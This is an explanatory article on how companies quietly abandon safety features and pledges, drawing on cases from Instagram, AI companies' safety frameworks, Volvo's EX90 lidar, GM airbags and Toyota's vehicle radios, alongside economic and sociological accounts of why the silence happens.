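# How publicly promised safety features and pledges are quietly dropped by technology companies

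## What it means for a safety promise to disappear quietly

Technology companies announce safety features and make public pledges, and some of these promises later end without any notice to the people who rely on them. In December 2022 Twitter removed a banner that had pointed users to suicide-prevention hotlines when they searched for certain terms. The public learned of the removal from a press report, *Twitter removes suicide prevention feature, says it's under revamp* (Dave, Potkin and Dang, 2022), which cited two people familiar with it who said that the company's new owner, Elon Musk, had ordered it. Twitter described the removal as temporary only after the story ran. About 15 hours after the first report, Musk replied, "False, it is still there", according to the broadcaster VOA. By that Saturday the banner had returned to searches about suicide and domestic violence, but it was unclear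 whether it had returned for the other subjects it used to cover, among them child sexual exploitation and natural disasters.

Quiet abandonment means that a company ends, removes or never delivers a promised safeguard without publicly identifying the change when it happens. The term does not imply that the change was wrong, because a company can also make a sensible change quietly.

### Features and pledges

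A safety feature is a part of a product that the company says protects its users or others. One example is the lidar, a laser sensor for spotting obstacles, that Volvo promised for its EX90 electric car. Another is Instagram's "Take a Break", which the head of Instagram, Mosseri (2021), announced in *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online*. He wrote that the app would ask people who had been scrolling for a while to stop, and that teenagers would get notifications suggesting they turn on regular reminders. The feature was live in six countries at first, and he said it would reach everyone by early 2022. In principle, anyone with a phone and enough time can check claims like these.

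A safety pledge, or commitment, is a company's public promise to do something, or refrain from doing it, for the sake of safety. For example, a company may pledge to reserve a fixed share of its computing power for safety research, test products before release, publish the test results, or hold a product back until safeguards are ready. Most of what a company does to keep a pledge happens internally, so outsiders depend on what it publishes, on staff who talk, and on documents that come out in court. A company can therefore stop keeping a pledge long before outsiders see any change.

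AI companies make many of their safety pledges in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they test their models for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta; the first appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write them. Some frameworks include a pause commitment. In the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

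A model card (or system card) is a document that a company publishes with an AI model to report the model's abilities, its limits and the safety tests it went through. Unlike a framework, which covers future models, a card records what the company did with one model at one time. A card that is published late, or lacks a test the framework called for, can be the first public sign that a testing pledge has lapsed.

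### What can become of a promise

| Fate | What happens | Quiet abandonment? |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company delivers the safeguard and maintains it | No |
| Openly withdrawn | The company ends the promise and says so publicly at the time | No |
| Missed and admitted | The company fails to deliver and says so | No |
| Lapsed | The date passes with neither delivery nor explanation | Yes |
| Removed | The company takes the feature out of the product, or the pledge off the page, and announces nothing | Yes |
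| Weakened by rewording | The company edits the promise so that it binds less than before | Borderline if unannounced, since part of the promise survives |
| Advertised but not working | The company still lists the feature, which does not do what the company said | Yes if the company switched it off or never delivered it; borderline if it is merely faulty |

Anthropic's revision of its framework on 24 February 2026 counts as an open withdrawal. The company issued it as a new, numbered version and gave reasons. It also published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every textual change from the previous version. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies' frameworks change, reports that Anthropic has done this for each revision since version 2.2. People object to what Anthropic changed, but they could find the changes in the company's own documents.

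A lapse is harder to see because nothing happens on any particular day. In May 2026 the digital-rights group EFF pointed out that users were still waiting for Meta to add end-to-end encryption to group chats in Messenger, so that only the sender and recipients could read a message. In EFF's view, most promises by technology companies "just remain undelivered long enough to be forgotten." This is an advocacy group's impression and isn't based on a count, though it is consistent with the one large count discussed below.

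The removal of a small feature can be just as hard to notice. In May 2021 Instagram announced a setting that let people hide the like and view counts on posts. According to *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by the children's advocacy group Fairplay that drew on tests by outside researchers, Meta later replaced the option to hide views with one to hide shares, without announcing either change. Meta's *Timeline of tools, features, and resources to help support teens and parents* now describes the 2021 launch as a way to hide "public like counts" and does not mention views.

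The same timeline still lists the "nighttime nudges" of January 2024, prompts to close the app for teenagers who spend more than ten minutes on one part of Instagram late at night. Fairplay's testers could not trigger any in 2025. They could not tell from outside whether Meta had switched the nudges off, had broken them by accident, or was showing them only to some accounts, so the last row of the table gives a split answer.

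Zhu treats the rewording of a commitment as material if it alters at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is ("must" or "may"), how much the company will disclose, or what follows from a given result. For example, if a company promises to test for several dangers and later deletes one from the list, the commitment has narrowed if the list was introduced by "including", but not if it was introduced by "for example". Zhu also distinguishes removing a commitment from moving it out of the framework into a companion document. In nine cases, Zhu found that a company had changed a file's text while keeping the same web address or version label, which left hardly any trace of the edit.

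### The test for "quiet"

A safety promise disappears quietly when an ordinary person who relied on it, such as a parent or a driver, could not have learned of the change from the company when it happened. Such a person has no reason to compare two versions of a document line by line. News stories, leaks and outside research do not count as notice from the company, and neither does a confirmation that comes after a reporter calls. Twitter's banner disappeared quietly by both standards.

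Zhu asks nearly the same question of AI safety frameworks, namely whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. Zhu uses the answers to calculate the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. A middle category, "partially announced", covers cases where the company names the commitment but does not say how it changed. The US Federal Trade Commission raised a similar concern about privacy in 2024, warning that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to loosen its data practices and tell customers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment to its terms of service or privacy policy" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive practice*, 2024).

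Delays can be borderline cases however the test is worded. A company that announces a delay and gives a new date has been open about it, and if that date passes without comment, the promise has lapsed. But if the company says only "later", there is no date after which it has clearly broken its promise. Such a promise can stay pending for years, and it is fairest to describe it as undelivered and state how long it has been pending.

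A company can also drop a promise quietly by disclosing the change where few people look. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) collects examples from corporate climate pledges, where the same problem occurs. Shell gave notice of a dropped 2035 target in small print on page 49 of a report. UBS moved a target back ten years on page 44, using the word "replaced". Wells Fargo disclosed the end of its targets for emissions across its value chain in a dropdown on its website. None of these changes was secret, since a determined reader could have learned of each one from the company. Tatlow proposes a stricter standard, under which a company must make a change as visible as the original announcement. By that standard, a safety feature launched with a press release and retired in an investor filing has been dropped quietly, because buyers heard about the launch and had no reason to read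 the filing. If the test is only whether a determined reader could find the notice, the case is borderline, and where the notice appeared matters more than whether the change is called quiet.

Instagram's encrypted messages are borderline for a different reason. Meta withdrew the feature openly, but the feature had partly fulfilled a broader promise. As Sifaoui (2026) recalls in *Built to fail*, Mark Zuckerberg publicly committed Meta in 2019 to making encrypted, private communication the future of its products. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would end Instagram's encrypted option on 8 May, citing low use, and EFF gave it credit for being straightforward. Sifaoui objects that Meta's explanation omitted that the option was off by default and available only in some regions, which made low use likely. There was also a case for removal on the merits, since Meta's own analysis had projected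 that encryption by default could cut its reports of child abuse material to the American clearing house by around 65%. Users who read the notice learned that the option was ending, but not whether Meta was also dropping its 2019 commitment.

### Why a quiet exit matters more than an open one

When a company announces that it is removing a safety feature, users still lose the protection, but they have a chance to adjust. Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* reports that Instagram's users had weeks of warning before encryption ended, and that Meta told those with affected chats how to download their messages and pointed people who wanted encryption to WhatsApp. That chance matters a great deal to some users. NNEDV's *The Rollback of Instagram Encryption, and What It Means for Survivor Safety*, written for advocates who work with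 victims of domestic violence, describes encryption as "something closer to infrastructure" for many survivors. A survivor who does not know it is gone will keep writing things they would otherwise have kept off the platform, instead of moving the conversation elsewhere.

Meta launched Teen Accounts, a more restricted kind of Instagram account, in September 2024 with the stated aim of giving parents "peace of mind". A parent who trusts that promise may watch less closely, so if a protection then stops working, the child loses both the safeguard and some of the supervision. Fairplay's testers found that the parents' view of a supervised account gave no sign that Instagram had recommended violent and self-harm material to the teenager, and they warned of "a false sense of security".

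Buyers may pay more for a car because of a sensor, and lawmakers may decide that a rule is unnecessary because companies already do what it would require. Fairplay notes that Meta announced Teen Accounts just before an important hearing on the Kids Online Safety Act in the US House of Representatives, and argues that Meta did so partly to reassure lawmakers. Fairplay campaigns for that law, and the timing alone does not prove the motive. Whatever the company's motive, a decision not to regulate stays in place after the feature that justified it is dropped, and nobody will reopen the decision without knowing that the feature is gone. Quiet changes to AI companies' safety frameworks matter even more, because the European Union and California now use those frameworks to hold the companies to account. Both have rules on revisions, but Zhu points out that neither requires a company to identify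 every commitment it has changed.

### Detection bias

A dropped promise can become a case report only if somebody notices that it was dropped. This creates detection bias, which limits every claim about how often companies abandon their promises.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines 1,041 firms that had set emissions targets for 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets and 88 failed. The targets of the other 320 "disappeared", meaning that the firms never disclosed the outcome. A search of press coverage found reports on three of the failures and none of the disappearances, so a collection of cases drawn from the news would have included only three of the 408 firms that failed or never disclosed the outcome.

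All three of those firms had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Of the 78 sustainability reports that the researchers could find for failed firms, only 26 did so. The cases that reach the public therefore tend to involve candid companies, and Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish those companies more than the ones that hid their failures.

Not every disappearance is a broken promise. Some firms had replaced the 2020 target with a more ambitious one that had a later date. Among disappeared firms whose targets were absolute amounts, 63.2% would have missed them, based on their own emissions figures. The others, more than a third, would have met their targets but did not report it.

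Detection bias also distorts research into what predicts that a promise will be quietly dropped. Journalists, litigants and campaigners watch large consumer companies closely, so a collection of known cases will include many of these companies whether or not they drop more promises than others. They may even drop fewer. In the climate data, firms that got more press coverage of their emissions had fewer disappeared targets. The campaign group Issue One keeps a database of broken promises by the largest technology companies. Such a database can show that a promise was broken and how, but it can't show how often companies break promises, because it leaves out the promises they kept and the breaches nobody caught.

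Watchers also make the opposite mistake and report a feature as gone when it has only changed form. Fairplay concluded that Take a Break appeared to have been discontinued because its test accounts received no prompt to switch the reminders on in March, June or July 2025, and the settings offered no such option. A year later, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026), an account of trial testimony, reported that Meta had made the feature the default for teenagers since launching Teen Accounts in 2024. Both observations may be accurate, since a reminder that is already on needs no prompt to switch it on. Meta could have settled the matter in its timeline. It says there that it has "consolidated" some tools with others, and notes that one of them, Quiet Mode, became part of a new Sleep Mode, but the entry for Take a Break has no such note.

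## Why a company would drop a promise without saying so

A company can usually announce the removal of a safeguard in a paragraph, so its silence needs explaining as much as the removal does. Economists have explained why people abandon promises they meant to keep. Sociologists who study organisations have two explanations for why nobody mentions it afterwards, which lead to different predictions about what a company will leave out.

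### Benefits now, costs later

Many promises suffer from time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that looks best when it is announced no longer does once other people have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe the problem for governments. A government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain might declare that it will never pay for levees there. But if houses go up anyway, protecting them becomes the best policy, and builders who understand this will build. Their patent example comes closer to a company's promise. The prospect of a patent encourages people to invent, but once the invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), published when the two economists won, adds the case of a government that pledges a tax cut for investment and withdraws it after companies have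 invested.

A company benefits from a safety promise before it pays to keep it. A carmaker that announces a new sensor gets praise and orders straight away, but the bill for parts and engineers comes later, when many buyers have already signed. Kydland and Prescott use a two-period model to show why the best plan at the start may not be followed later. That plan takes account of how policy in period two affects choices in period one, because people choose with the future in mind. By period two, those choices can't be changed, so a policymaker who picks the best remaining option ignores that effect.

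An executive could make a promise in good faith and later, with the same values, prefer to drop it. Kydland and Prescott point out that short-sightedness doesn't cause this change, since their policymaker weighs the whole future at every step.

Kydland and Prescott assume that the public sees the reversal coming, which fits companies less well. If customers reasoned that way, they would ignore any safety promise that the company wasn't bound to keep, and a company would gain nothing by making one. Investors seem to come close to reasoning this way. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre-announcement signals*, found that the stock market responded well to early product announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, and did not respond to those that a company could easily take back. Parents and drivers have less information. A customer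 who never learns that the last promise lapsed has no reason to discount the next one, so dropping a promise quietly also protects the value of future announcements.

### Keeping, admitting or hiding

Invented numbers can illustrate when a company does better by dropping a promise quietly. Suppose keeping the promise would cost the company C = 40 from now on, and withdrawing it openly would cost W = 10, mostly through bad press and annoyed customers. Dropping it quietly costs nothing unless somebody notices, in which case the company loses L = 25, because people punish the concealment as well as the removal. If p is the chance that somebody notices, the expected cost of dropping the promise quietly is p × L.

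At p = 0.2, a quiet exit costs 5 on average, half as much as an announcement. The two cost the same at p = 0.4, and above that the company does better to announce. Keeping the promise costs 40, while a quiet exit costs only 25 even if discovery is certain. With these numbers, better monitoring can lead the company to announce that it is dropping the promise, but not to keep it.

Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, proved a general version of this for law enforcement. In their model, an authority examines people with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone it finds has committed a harmful act, while anyone who confesses first pays a smaller, certain sanction r. Offenders confess if r is no more than p × s, and people commit the act if their benefit is at least as large as the smaller of r and p × s. If the authority sets r equal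 to p × s, every offender confesses, and exactly as many people offend as would without the option to confess. Similarly, a company drops a promise whenever C is greater than the smaller of W and p × L.

Confession is still useful in their model because the authority doesn't have to search for people who come forward. Likewise, outsiders don't have to search for a withdrawal that a company announces. But an authority can choose r by taking the other numbers into account, whereas nobody sets W, which depends on how customers, journalists and investors react. They may react most strongly when a company is open about dropping a promise, as Jiang and colleagues feared with climate targets.

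For keeping to win, both W and p × L have to exceed C. Changing one penalty without the other gives quite different results:

| Change to the example (C = 40) | W | L | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25 | Quiet exit if p is below 0.4, open withdrawal above |
| Much heavier loss for concealment | 10 | 200 | Quiet exit if p is below 0.05, open withdrawal above |
| Heavier loss for open withdrawal only | 50 | 25 | Quiet exit at every value of p |
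| Heavier losses for both | 50 | 100 | Quiet exit if p is below 0.4, keeping above |

As the third row shows, if campaigners attack every company that admits to dropping a promise and rarely catch the ones that hide it, they make silence more attractive. A company may drop even a promise that costs little to keep. If C falls to 8 in the original example, keeping the promise becomes the best choice once p exceeds 0.32, but below that the company still saves money by dropping the safeguard.

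These calculations assume a single decision-maker who knows p and can't change it. Real companies have some control over p, since they choose how vaguely to word a promise and how much outsiders may inspect. A promise can also lapse without anyone deciding to drop it.

### Products that never arrived

Researchers have studied a similar problem in software, where "vaporware" means a product that a company announces long before it is ready and delivers late or never. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) looked at 123 important software products announced before their release between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% arrived more than three months late. These delays don't show deceit, since software is hard to schedule, but a company can have a reason to announce what it may not deliver. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established firm that faces a possible rival when neither knows how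 large the market will be. The firm may falsely announce a product to keep the rival out. Such an announcement serves its purpose even if the product never appears, as a safety pledge may if it persuades lawmakers to wait. Companies also do not always carry out the share buybacks they announce.

Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that had missed a launch date and found that announcing the delay cut the firm's market value by 5.25% on average. This is a rough guide to what an open admission costs. The figure is too high, because part of the fall reflects the delay itself, which investors would have discovered eventually, but it is still large enough to make a manager hesitate to admit a broken promise.

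The risk of not being believed next time deters a company from bluffing only if people notice the bluff. Mukherjee argues in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* that watchful consumers and media now penalize companies for vaporware after the fact. This is more reassuring for ordinary products than for safety features. Customers waiting for a word processor know they don't have it, but a driver may never need the emergency function that the company left out, and a parent can't see a warning that failed to appear on a child's phone.

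### Decoupling

Sociologists explain dropped promises without assuming that a manager calculates p. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) observe that organisations adopt many policies and departments because outsiders expect them, and gain legitimacy by having them. Following such a policy to the letter may interfere with the work, so the organisation keeps the policy on display but departs from it in daily practice, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

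Meyer and Rowan describe how organisations sustain the gap between their policies and their work. They make goals vague, so that hospitals promise to treat patients rather than cure them. They avoid collecting data on results, or keep it out of sight, and they minimise inspection or turn it into a ritual. Boards and accrediting agencies help sustain the gap because they often prefer to take things on trust. Meyer and Rowan think that admitting the policy doesn't fit the work would damage the legitimacy the policy was meant to provide. In the cost comparison, W is high and the organisation's own habits keep p low.

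They also expect a wider gap where outsiders cannot easily judge the output, as with schools and research units. Pledges about internal safety research should therefore diverge more from practice than promises about an app button.

Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, adds that talk, decisions and products can satisfy different audiences. He describes a Swedish city whose leading politicians ranked 44 possible investments before an election and put a new school at the top. They campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked it next to last. The budget a month later left it out, and the city built only one of the budgeted projects that year, a new town hall. Voters had wanted to hear about a school, and after the election the politicians no longer needed to talk about one. Brunsson notes that no individual has to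 be inconsistent for this to happen, because different groups within an organisation may do the talking, the deciding and the building. A later essay, *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency*, describes "reverse coupling", in which an organisation's actions counteract its ambitious talk and so compensate for it.

### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a different explanation by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its boosters. Engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had advised against launching below 53°F, but it was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A presidential commission concluded that NASA managers had suppressed warnings and broken rules to stay on schedule.

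Vaughan believed this at first. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she recounts checking the three most controversial apparent violations against NASA's own procedures and finding that the managers had followed the rules. Her verdict was "mistake, not misconduct". People throughout the agency knew about the O-ring damage but had come to regard it as an acceptable risk. The organisation's layers and specialisms kept them from seeing how serious it was, an effect she calls structural secrecy. At the lowest level of the review before each launch, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. The top level saw only two pages in ten minutes, with the contradictory data left out. Outside safety regulators visited rarely and depended on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

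Something similar could easily happen to a safety promise. A communications team announces a feature, an engineering team removes it two years later during a redesign, and a third team writes the release notes. Each team knows its own part, but nobody compares the product with the original announcement. This kind of explanation can excuse too much, though. When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, complained that she made them "sound like puppets."

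The two accounts make different predictions. Suppose a company removes two protections from an app and adds two others. If decoupling is at work, the release notes will tend to mention the additions and omit the removals. Under structural secrecy, the notes will mention whichever changes the writer knew about, so additions are as likely to be left out as removals. In the AI safety frameworks, weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings, which Zhu takes as a sign of decoupling. Zhu does not infer intent, because the people who write changelogs may simply be proud of the new measures.

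A collection of dropped promises can't settle the matter, because it contains no improvements to compare them with. Even if a comparison clearly showed that companies advertise additions and hide cuts, the pattern could come from either habit or a deliberate weighing of W against p × L. To tell which, an investigator would need internal messages that show whether anyone discussed making an announcement.

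### Innocent explanations

A company may be unable to keep a promise because a supplier goes bankrupt or delivers parts that fail their tests. It may then spend months looking for a replacement. During that time it has nothing definite to tell customers, and if it announced that the feature was dead, it could turn out to be wrong. According to the Nobel Prize's summary, binding rules leave governments less room to respond when something unexpected happens. A company that could never drop a promise would have the same problem.

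Sometimes a company replaces a safeguard with a better one, as happened with some of the climate targets that disappeared and may have happened with Instagram's break reminders. A company may also learn that the promise was a mistake. People learn to dismiss warnings that appear too often, and a safety test that once looked informative may turn out to measure very little. Keeping either just to be consistent would use money and attention that could go toward protecting people.

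Some promises have only moved. Zhu found eight commitments that companies had moved from a safety framework into another document or a non-binding section, in revisions that came with some account of the changes. The companies did not mention six of these moves. In one revision, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a compliance document, but its account of the revision did not connect the commitments to that document. Someone who read only the framework would think the commitments were gone. Large companies also change thousands of details a year, and a notice for every one would make the few that matter hard to find.

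These explanations account better for dropping a promise than for doing so silently. A good reason should make an announcement less damaging. If it cut W from 10 to 2 in the original example, a quiet exit would benefit the company only when p was below 0.08. Silence therefore counts slightly against the company. It is weak evidence because a headline about a missing safety feature may leave out the reason, and the staff who know the reason may not be those who write to customers. Evidence from the time is a better guide. A company with a real substitute can name it and show that it was working when the old feature was removed, and one whose supplier failed will have letters and test results that predate the removal.

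### Candidate predictors

If this reasoning is right, six conditions should make a quiet exit more likely.

- The cost of keeping the promise rises. This should lead to more open withdrawals as well as more quiet exits, so it predicts the end of a promise better than it predicts silence.
- The promise has no date or measurable end state, which keeps p low.
- No outsider is in a position to notice. Promises about internal work should do worse here than promises about features that anyone can try.
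- The promise loses its sponsor inside the company. A successor has less to be embarrassed about, and may not know that the promise exists.
- Political demand fades. The hearing or election that made the promise useful passes, as it did for the school in Brunsson's city.
- Competitors apply pressure. A rival without the safeguard can charge less or release sooner, which makes the promise more expensive to keep. The same race can tempt companies to announce safeguards that they are not yet able to deliver.

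## Case reports from the car industry

A car buyer can see whether a promised sensor is on the roof, but not whether any software uses it. Volvo, for example, promised both a lidar sensor and a reduction in crashes that depended on software. The two promises ended at different times, and Volvo was more open about one than the other.

### What Volvo promised

Volvo signed a supply contract with Luminar, an American lidar maker, in March 2020. In September 2022 it announced that its next electric flagship, the EX90, would have a lidar built into the roofline. Volvo Cars' *Through the eyes of a Volvo car* (2022) opened by forecasting that severe accidents would fall "by up to 20 per cent". Volvo Cars' *A new era for safety* (2022), released the next day, described the lidar as "coming standard". Volvo later likened lidar to seatbelts and airbags, according to *Volvo terminates Luminar lidar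 deal* (2025), a report on the trade site Optics.org.

It was easy to check whether the lidar was fitted as standard, but much harder to test the 20% figure, partly because any reduction between nothing and a fifth fits "up to 20 per cent". Volvo Cars attributed the figure to its own research on adding lidar to an already safe car, and a footnote cited the company's accident database as the source for the frequencies of the crash scenarios. The figure was a projection, because no EX90 was on the road yet. Volvo also said in the release that overall crash avoidance could improve by up to 9%, and that the lidar could detect a pedestrian 250 metres away or a tyre on a black road at 120 metres. The release gave no date by which the car's software would act on what the lidar detected.

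Another Volvo Cars release attributed the same 20% to "our software and sensors" together, as the company learned from data its cars gathered on the road. By that wording, a car with the sensor but not the software did not yet provide the promised protection.

### A sensor without its software

The EX90 went into production in 2024, after problems with the lidar software had delayed it significantly. The cars had Luminar's Iris sensor on the roof, but Electrek's *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation* reports that the functions meant to use it never arrived. Smy's *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* contradicts this, listing adaptive cruise control, automatic parking and emergency braking among the functions that used lidar. Volvo's later statement supports Electrek's account, because it refers to abandoned "plans to develop LiDAR-based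 functions".

Volvo seems to have used the sensors to gather data. AutoTechInsight's *Volvo pays US$1,900 to Norwegian EX90, ES90 owners over lidar drop* reports that the company will phase out data collection in cars already delivered. Owners therefore paid for hardware that may have helped Volvo's engineers but gave drivers no lidar-based protection.

In March 2025, Volvo said it would put the lidar in a second car, the ES90. By September it had decided to make the lidar optional, according to heise online's *Lidar manufacturer Luminar loses Volvo as a customer, slides into insolvency*. On 23 September the company's Norwegian branch opened orders for the 2026 EX90 with a press release, Volvo Cars' *EX90 får raskere lading* (2025). The release described several new safety functions, including warnings of slippery roads and an automatic emergency call if the driver stops responding, but did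 not mention lidar. The small print said that specifications could change without notice.

Decoupling would predict an announcement that lists additions and leaves out a reduction. The Norwegian release is weak evidence of it, though, because Volvo planned at the time to keep lidar as standard equipment until April 2026, and whoever wrote the release may not have known about the decision. The omission mattered mainly to people who ordered a car that autumn expecting lidar and did not get it.

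### How the change came out

The public first learned of the decision from the supplier, Luminar, which disclosed it in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission at the end of October 2025. Electrek's *Volvo set to ditch lidar for 2026 and Luminar is big mad* (2025) quotes the passage reporting that Volvo, Luminar's largest customer, would stop fitting the Iris as standard on both cars from April 2026 but keep it as an option. Volvo had also put off deciding, from 2027 to 2029 at the earliest, whether to use lidar in its next generation of cars. Luminar had made a claim against Volvo for "significant damages" and suspended further commitments of sensors.

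Luminar wrote the filing for investors, and few EX90 owners would have seen it. Stumpf (2025) notes in *Volvo Bet Big On A Lidar Company. Why Is It Backing Off?* that the technology news site TechCrunch spotted it. According to Manufacturing Dive, Volvo notified customers on 11 November, nearly two weeks after the filing.

Volvo's support page *EX90 and ES90 cars without a lidar* says that both models had previously been available only with a lidar, and that production without one would start "already in 2025". It cites customer demand and limited supply, and Volvo promises to contact buyers whose orders are affected. The page does not mention the 20% figure or say what will happen to lidar functions in cars already on the road. Jalopnik's *Volvo Ends Relationship With Luminar, Drops Lidar For 2026 Models* called the announcement "vague".

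Volvo gave Luminar written notice on 14 November that it was ending the contract, and Luminar disclosed this in a second filing on 17 November. A day later, Volvo confirmed that it would remove the lidar altogether from the 2026 model year onwards, in a statement quoted in *Volvo Has Dropped Luminar and Lidar for 2026 Models* (Ismail, 2025). In that statement, Volvo openly withdrew the sensor from new cars and mentioned customers with affected orders, but it said nothing about the software that existing owners were waiting for.

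Luminar filed for bankruptcy protection on 15 December. It sold its lidar assets for $33 million, and its plan of liquidation took effect on 6 April 2026, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that advised some of its creditors. In July 2026, Henrik Juel Teige, a spokesman for Volvo in Norway, confirmed that the company had "discontinued its plans" for the lidar functions. Volvo was paying Norwegian owners NOK 18,000 each, about $1,900.

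| Date | Step | How outsiders could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Volvo promises lidar as standard and cites the 20% figure | Public: press releases |
| From 2024 | Volvo delivers cars without working lidar functions | Quiet: the functions had no due date and simply did not appear |
| September 2025 | Volvo decides to make lidar optional | Quiet until the supplier's filing |
| End of October 2025 | Luminar discloses the decision | Public, but in a document for investors |
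| 11 November 2025 | Volvo notifies customers | Public, but much less prominent than the launch |
| 14–18 November 2025 | Volvo ends the contract and drops the sensor | Public: Luminar's second filing and Volvo's statements to the press |
| July 2026 | Volvo confirms that the functions will never come and compensates owners | Public |

Compensation differs by country. Electrek reports €1,500 for Dutch buyers, C$2,000 for Canadians and about $1,500 in optional packages for Americans, such as maintenance or charging credits. In Sweden, Volvo had cut the price of affected pending orders by SEK 16,000 the previous November. Norway had registered 1,649 EX90s in 2025 by 22 September, so compensating the owners of those cars alone would cost about NOK 30 million. Volvo's willingness to pay counts against the idea that it wanted the matter forgotten, although reporters had been covering it for eight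 months by then.

### Who was at fault

In a November statement, Volvo called the removal "a direct result of Luminar's failure to meet its contractual obligations" and said it wanted to limit its exposure to supply problems. Volvo had good reason to worry about relying on Luminar for a standard part. Luminar's founder had resigned as chief executive in May during an ethics inquiry, and the company was running out of cash and had $429 million of debt.

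Luminar said Volvo had caused the damage by backing out. According to figures from the insolvency proceedings reported by heise online, Volvo indicated in early 2022 that it would order 1.1 million sensors, then bought fewer than 10,000. Luminar had spent $200 million on the partnership, including $52 million on a factory in Mexico. These figures come from Luminar, which was seeking damages, and the indicated order may not have been binding.

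Volvo first decided to make the lidar optional. Luminar then suspended further commitments to Volvo and stopped paying for the Iris sensors it had been buying for Volvo's cars, and its main supplier of those sensors gave it notice of breach. Volvo's notice to customers, which cited "limited supply", came after that. A shortage can therefore explain why Volvo began building cars without lidar in 2025, some months ahead of plan. It explains the earlier decision to make it optional less well, unless Volvo already expected the shortage, which is possible given Luminar's finances.

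Volvo had also sold the cars for about a year while Luminar was still a working supplier without delivering the software functions, so Luminar's collapse doesn't explain why they were missing. Other carmakers struggled with the same task. Polestar, Volvo's sister company, dropped its plan to offer Luminar's lidar because its software could not process the data, and a joint project with Mercedes-Benz also failed. Most likely, the software proved harder to develop than Volvo had expected, which made an expensive sensor difficult to justify, and Luminar's crisis then led Volvo to drop it. The public statements can't confirm or refute this explanation, though internal documents could.

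They also don't show how much safety the cars lost. Volvo maintains that they are just as safe "with or without a lidar", and the EX90 still has cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors. Smy notes that the EX90 received five stars from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing body, in the same month that Volvo dropped the sensor. But a high rating without lidar doesn't contradict Volvo's 2022 claim that lidar would make an already safe car safer. Either that claim was right and future buyers lost a possible improvement, or the gain would have been close to zero and Volvo had advertised a benefit it could not deliver.

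### General Motors' airbags

Fifty years earlier, General Motors had also planned to introduce a new safety device, the airbag, on a large scale. In the early 1970s, American regulators wanted cars to protect people who did not fasten their seatbelts. General Motors built about 1,000 Chevrolets with airbags in 1973, mostly for fleets, and then offered airbags as an option on some large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs for the model years 1974 to 1976. It had prepared to build roughly 100,000 of these cars a year, but it sold about 10,000 over the three years and then dropped the option.

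The company said it dropped the option because of weak demand. Safety campaigners replied that it had barely advertised the airbags and that dealers had steered customers away from them. Low sales fit both explanations, since people rarely buy an option they haven't heard of. The withdrawal was visible because the option disappeared from the order list and both sides argued publicly about the sales figures while the government considered making airbags compulsory.

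The US Supreme Court's 1983 State Farm decision describes what happened next. In 1976 the Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, suspended the planned requirement for automatic protection and instead proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars. General Motors agreed to take part. Coleman's successor thought a demonstration unnecessary and required automatic protection in all new cars, starting with large ones in the 1982 model year. The demonstration never took place because the government had replaced the agreement with a rule, not because General Motors had quietly abandoned it.

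That rule let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. Regulators had expected airbags in about 60% of new cars, but by 1981 the manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Many of those belts could be detached, so the regulators concluded that the rule might save few lives and withdrew it. The court held that they had not justified the withdrawal, in part because they had never considered simply requiring airbags. The case shows that companies can comply with a safety requirement without supplying the device regulators had expected. Regulators discovered this before the cars were built because they could compare the manufacturers' plans with their own forecast.

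### Toyota's vehicle radio

In April 2018 Toyota announced that it would start putting short-range radios in Toyota and Lexus cars sold in the United States in 2021, and aimed to have them in most of its models by the mid-2020s. Each car would broadcast its position and speed several times a second, so that other cars could warn their drivers of a collision before either driver could see the danger. The radios would use a frequency band that the Federal Communications Commission had reserved for road safety in 1999.

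A year later Toyota told the commission in a letter that it was halting the plan. It said other carmakers needed to commit to the technology and the federal government needed to protect the frequencies. Both concerns were reasonable. These radios are useful only if other cars have compatible ones, and Ford had announced in January 2019 that it would use a rival system based on mobile-phone technology. In November 2020 the commission gave more than half of the band to Wi-Fi and assigned the rest to the rival system.

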